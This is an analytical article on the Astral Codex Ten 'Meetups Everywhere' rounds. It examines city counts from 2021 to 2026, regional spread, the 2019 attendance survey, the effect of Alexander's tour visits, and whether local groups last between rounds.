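Alexander announced meetups in 170 cities when Meetups Everywhere returned in autumn 2021, and in 205 a year later. The next three autumn rounds were all smaller, and most of the growth since then has been in the spring rounds.

| Round | Cities announced |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 170 |
| Spring 2022 | about 70 |
| Autumn 2022 | 205 |
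| Spring 2023 | over 80 |
| Autumn 2023 | 183 |
| Spring 2024 | over 80 |
| Autumn 2024 | 171 |
| Spring 2025 | over 180 |
| Autumn 2025 | over 180 |
| Spring 2026 | over 180 |

The exact figures Alexander announced are close to the counts in the lists themselves. The autumn 2022 list on Astral Codex Ten has 205 entries, as he announced. The 2021 list has 175 cities and one online meetup, slightly more than he announced, probably because he added latecomers after writing the introduction. The Bangkok host mentioned joining very late. By the lists' counts, the number of cities grew by 17% between the two rounds, a little less than the 21% the announced figures would give.

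Part of the fall after 2022 may come from a change in what counts as a city. Skyler, who has coordinated the rounds since early 2023, often lists only one of several nearby meetups. The 2022 list, from Mingyuan's time, had separate meetups in Delft and The Hague, and in Chicago and neighboring Evanston. Merging such pairs lowers the count even if just as many people attend. But Skyler can't have merged nearby meetups very strictly. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024), that autumn's list, includes his plans to attend meetups in both Boston and Newton, presumably the Boston suburb, and two entries for Tokyo, one in English and one in Japanese.

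It is harder to explain why the number of cities in the spring round more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Alexander didn't comment on the jump in *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, his next call for organizers. He may have started to promote the two rounds equally, but he had already written in *Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* that he tried to make a big deal of the meetups twice a year.

The jump may also be smaller than it looks. Alexander gave the figure as over 80 two springs in a row, then as over 180 for three consecutive rounds. The introductions to *Meetups Everywhere 2025* and *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* are nearly identical, so he or Skyler evidently starts from the previous text and may not always update the number. If a round described as "over 80" actually had 110 cities, the description would still be true, but some of the growth would have come earlier.

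### Where the cities are

The two complete counts are divided below by the regions used in the lists. Europe includes Istanbul and Tbilisi, and the United States includes San Juan, Puerto Rico.

| Region | Autumn 2021 | Autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83 | 89 |
| Europe | 60 | 71 |
| Asia and Oceania | 14 | 22 |
| Canada | 8 | 9 |
| Africa and the Middle East | 6 | 8 |
| Latin America | 4 | 6 |
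| Total | 175 | 205 |

The United States and Europe had 82% of the cities in 2021 and 78% in 2022. Asia and Oceania grew fastest among the larger regions, but this was mostly a recovery from the pandemic. Six of the region's eight additional cities were in Australia and New Zealand, which went from four cities to ten after lockdowns had disrupted the 2021 round there.

The autumn 2024 list again has 22 cities in Asia and Oceania, including three in Vietnam, which had none in 2022. Africa and the Middle East again have eight, although that now includes Istanbul, which Alexander had previously listed under Europe. Almost all of the fall in the total, from 205 to 171, was therefore in Europe and the Americas.

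The rounds reach every continent except Antarctica, but they barely reach Africa. Three African cities had meetups in 2021 (Ife, Lagos and Johannesburg) and two in 2022 (Cape Town and Dar es Salaam). No African city was on both lists, so coverage there depended on a few volunteers. South America had three cities in 2021 and four in 2022.

### Why the number of cities is a poor guide to attendance

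Alexander mentioned Baghdad in the introductions to three autumn lists in a row. In 2022 he gave it as one of two examples of places where volunteers had arranged meetups, and in *Meetups Everywhere 2023* he described meetups "from Baghdad to Bangalore to Buenos Aires". In the 2024 list, the Baghdad host wrote that nobody had come to the three meetups held so far.

Other entries counted as cities were conditional or incomplete. The host in Gulf Breeze, Florida, warned in 2021 and 2022 that they wouldn't be there unless someone emailed first. In the 2021 list, the Bangalore meetup was online because of COVID, Sydney's was probably going to be on Zoom, and Lund had only a form for people to register interest.

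Meetups in new cities are also likely to be small, because most places with many readers were already taking part. Hosts planned 111 meetups in 2019, and the 2022 round had 94 more. If each of those 94 had drawn five people (an invented figure), they would have added 470 people to the 1,476 who came in 2019. Attendance would then have grown by only about a third, while the number of meetups grew by 85%.

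### The 2019 survey

That attendance figure comes from Mingyuan's survey of the 2019 hosts, which Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex. Hosts reported that 81 of the 111 planned meetups had taken place. The results include a Montreal meetup with zero attendance.

Mean attendance was about 18 people per meetup, but the median was between five and ten. About twenty meetups had up to five people, about thirty had five to ten, and about thirty had more than ten. Boston had 140 people, New York 120 and Berkeley 105, together a quarter of the total.

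Attendance was concentrated well beyond the top three meetups. The fifty smaller meetups had at most 400 people between them, counting each at the top of its range, so the thirty largest had at least 1,076, or nearly three quarters of everyone who came. The meetups abroad that Alexander singled out were mostly small, with 25 people in Tel Aviv, nine each in Bangalore and Oslo, and four in Seoul.

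Alexander didn't know what had happened to the other 30 meetups. If they all took place and drew five to ten people each, total attendance was between about 1,630 and 1,780. But hosts whose meetups fell through or drew nobody else probably had less reason to answer a survey, so the missing meetups may not have added many people.

### How much difference Alexander made

Alexander also compared each city's turnout with its usual attendance. Overall, turnout was 2.3 times that of an average earlier meetup. It was 6.1 times as high in the cities on his tour and 1.6 times as high elsewhere.

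He doesn't say how many tour stops are behind the 6.1, but if these are plain averages across cities, their share can be worked out. Call it *w*:

- Turnout: 6.1*w* + 1.6(1 − *w*) = 2.3, so *w* is about 0.16.
- Mailing lists: new sign-ups equaled 170% of usual attendance on the tour, 58% elsewhere and 77% overall, so *w* is about 0.17.

The mailing-list figures cover 40 meetups, so about seven would have been tour stops. An average over seven cities can change a lot if one small group has a very large turnout.

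The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Alexander's presence either. He deliberately visited the biggest meetups, and big cities probably have more readers who rarely attend but might have come to any well-advertised meetup. Cities with no regular group had no usual attendance to compare with, so the average leaves out any growth there. Alexander thought the sign-up figures seemed implausibly large.

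Still, the gap between 6.1 and 1.6 is so wide that Alexander's visits very likely drew people. The lower number is the relevant one for most hosts, since he now attends only one or two meetups a round. It fits Northampton, Massachusetts, which he doesn't regularly visit, well. By 2026 meetups there usually drew four to six people and sometimes seven or eight, especially during a round, which is an increase of about half.

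### Attendance since 2021

Later attendance figures are less complete. Berkeley drew about 125 people in 2021, up from 105 in 2019, and Alexander attended both times. In *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, he wrote that attendance at the spring 2025 meetups had ranged from one person, the organizer, to around two hundred. The largest meetups were in big American cities, especially those with universities or tech hubs, and the smallest were in non-English-speaking countries.

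A blank in the attendance sheet linked from the call can mean either that the city had no meetup or that its host didn't report a number. The sheet's total is therefore a minimum for attendance, and the number of blanks doesn't show how many cities had no meetup.

The highest attendance has risen from 140 to about 200 since 2019, but that doesn't show what a host in an ordinary city can expect. Some hosts reported past attendance in the 2022 list. Kitchener-Waterloo in Canada had generally drawn 8 to 15 people in earlier rounds, and Oklahoma City had drawn four the year before. These figures are close to the typical meetup of 2019. However, hosts chose whether to include them, and those whose last meetup was poorly attended might have left the number out.

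### Whether groups outlast a round

Alexander writes in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* that some people who try a meetup love it and start going regularly, but he doesn't say how many. The lists can at least show how many cities were listed again in later rounds.

Of the 175 cities in the 2021 list, 118 (about two thirds) were also in the 2022 list. The proportion was almost the same in the United States and Europe. The other 57 dropped out and 87 new cities joined, for a net gain of 30.

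Not all of the 57 had lost their meetup. The Falmouth host had moved to nearby Penryn, and the Eindhoven host to Helmond. The three Russian cities and Dnipro, in Ukraine, were all missing after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, which is enough to explain their absence. Jakarta, Taipei and Bangkok were also on the 2021 list and missing in 2022, but were back in 2024.

A city's appearance in two rounds doesn't prove that a group lasted between them. Newcastle, in the north of England, was on both the 2021 and 2022 lists, but the 2022 host had never heard of an ACX meetup in the city or the region.

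The hosts' notes in the 2022 list are more informative. Sofia's group began with the 2021 round, when its host wasn't sure of finding another reader in Bulgaria. A year later, six to eight people from a pool of 13 were meeting monthly to discuss a blog post, a story or a book, and occasionally met for dinners, walks and board games. The group was still listed in autumn 2024 with a different contact, so it had probably continued after its founder stopped hosting.

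The group in Bellingham, Washington, also traced its first meeting to the 2021 round and was meeting monthly. A small group in Geneva had tried to meet monthly too. The Phoenix group met roughly every three months, and its 2022 meetup was its fifth since starting in the 2021 round. The Tokyo group had met monthly since September 2021, and by 2024 a second host was trying out a meetup in Japanese.

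Northampton's group is older, having started in the 2018 round. By 2022 it was aiming to meet every two weeks, and five to seven people usually came, out of a rotation of 15 to 20. Attendance dipped during the pandemic, but the group was still meeting in August 2026, though it apparently hadn't grown.

Brisbane's group, by contrast, had once met every month, but by 2022 it met only when there was a Meetups Everywhere round. The Perth host ran one meetup a year and invited someone else to take over. Both cities had new contacts by 2024. In places like these, the group meets only for the rounds, but they give local readers a meetup they otherwise wouldn't have.

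Alexander's 2021 tour may have helped start some groups. In the 2022 list, the Lisbon host wrote that the group had been meeting monthly for about a year, and the host in Cambridge, England, wrote that theirs was almost a year old. Both groups' start dates roughly match his visits. However, neither host credited him, and both cities would have had an advertised meetup without him.

Hosts can misremember when their groups first met. The Budapest host dated the group's first meeting to the 2020 round, but there was no round that year.

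A bigger problem is that these histories come only from people who volunteered again. Someone whose group had folded by 2022 had no reason to fill in the form and describe how it ended. The successes show that one advertised meetup can be enough to start a lasting group, even in a city where the host expected nobody, but they can't show how often this happens. Finding out would require contacting every host from a single round a year or two later, including those in cities that had since dropped off the list. In 2019, Alexander expected to do something similar by surveying the organizers again the following year to find out how many newcomers had stayed, but by then the blog was offline and most groups could not meet.
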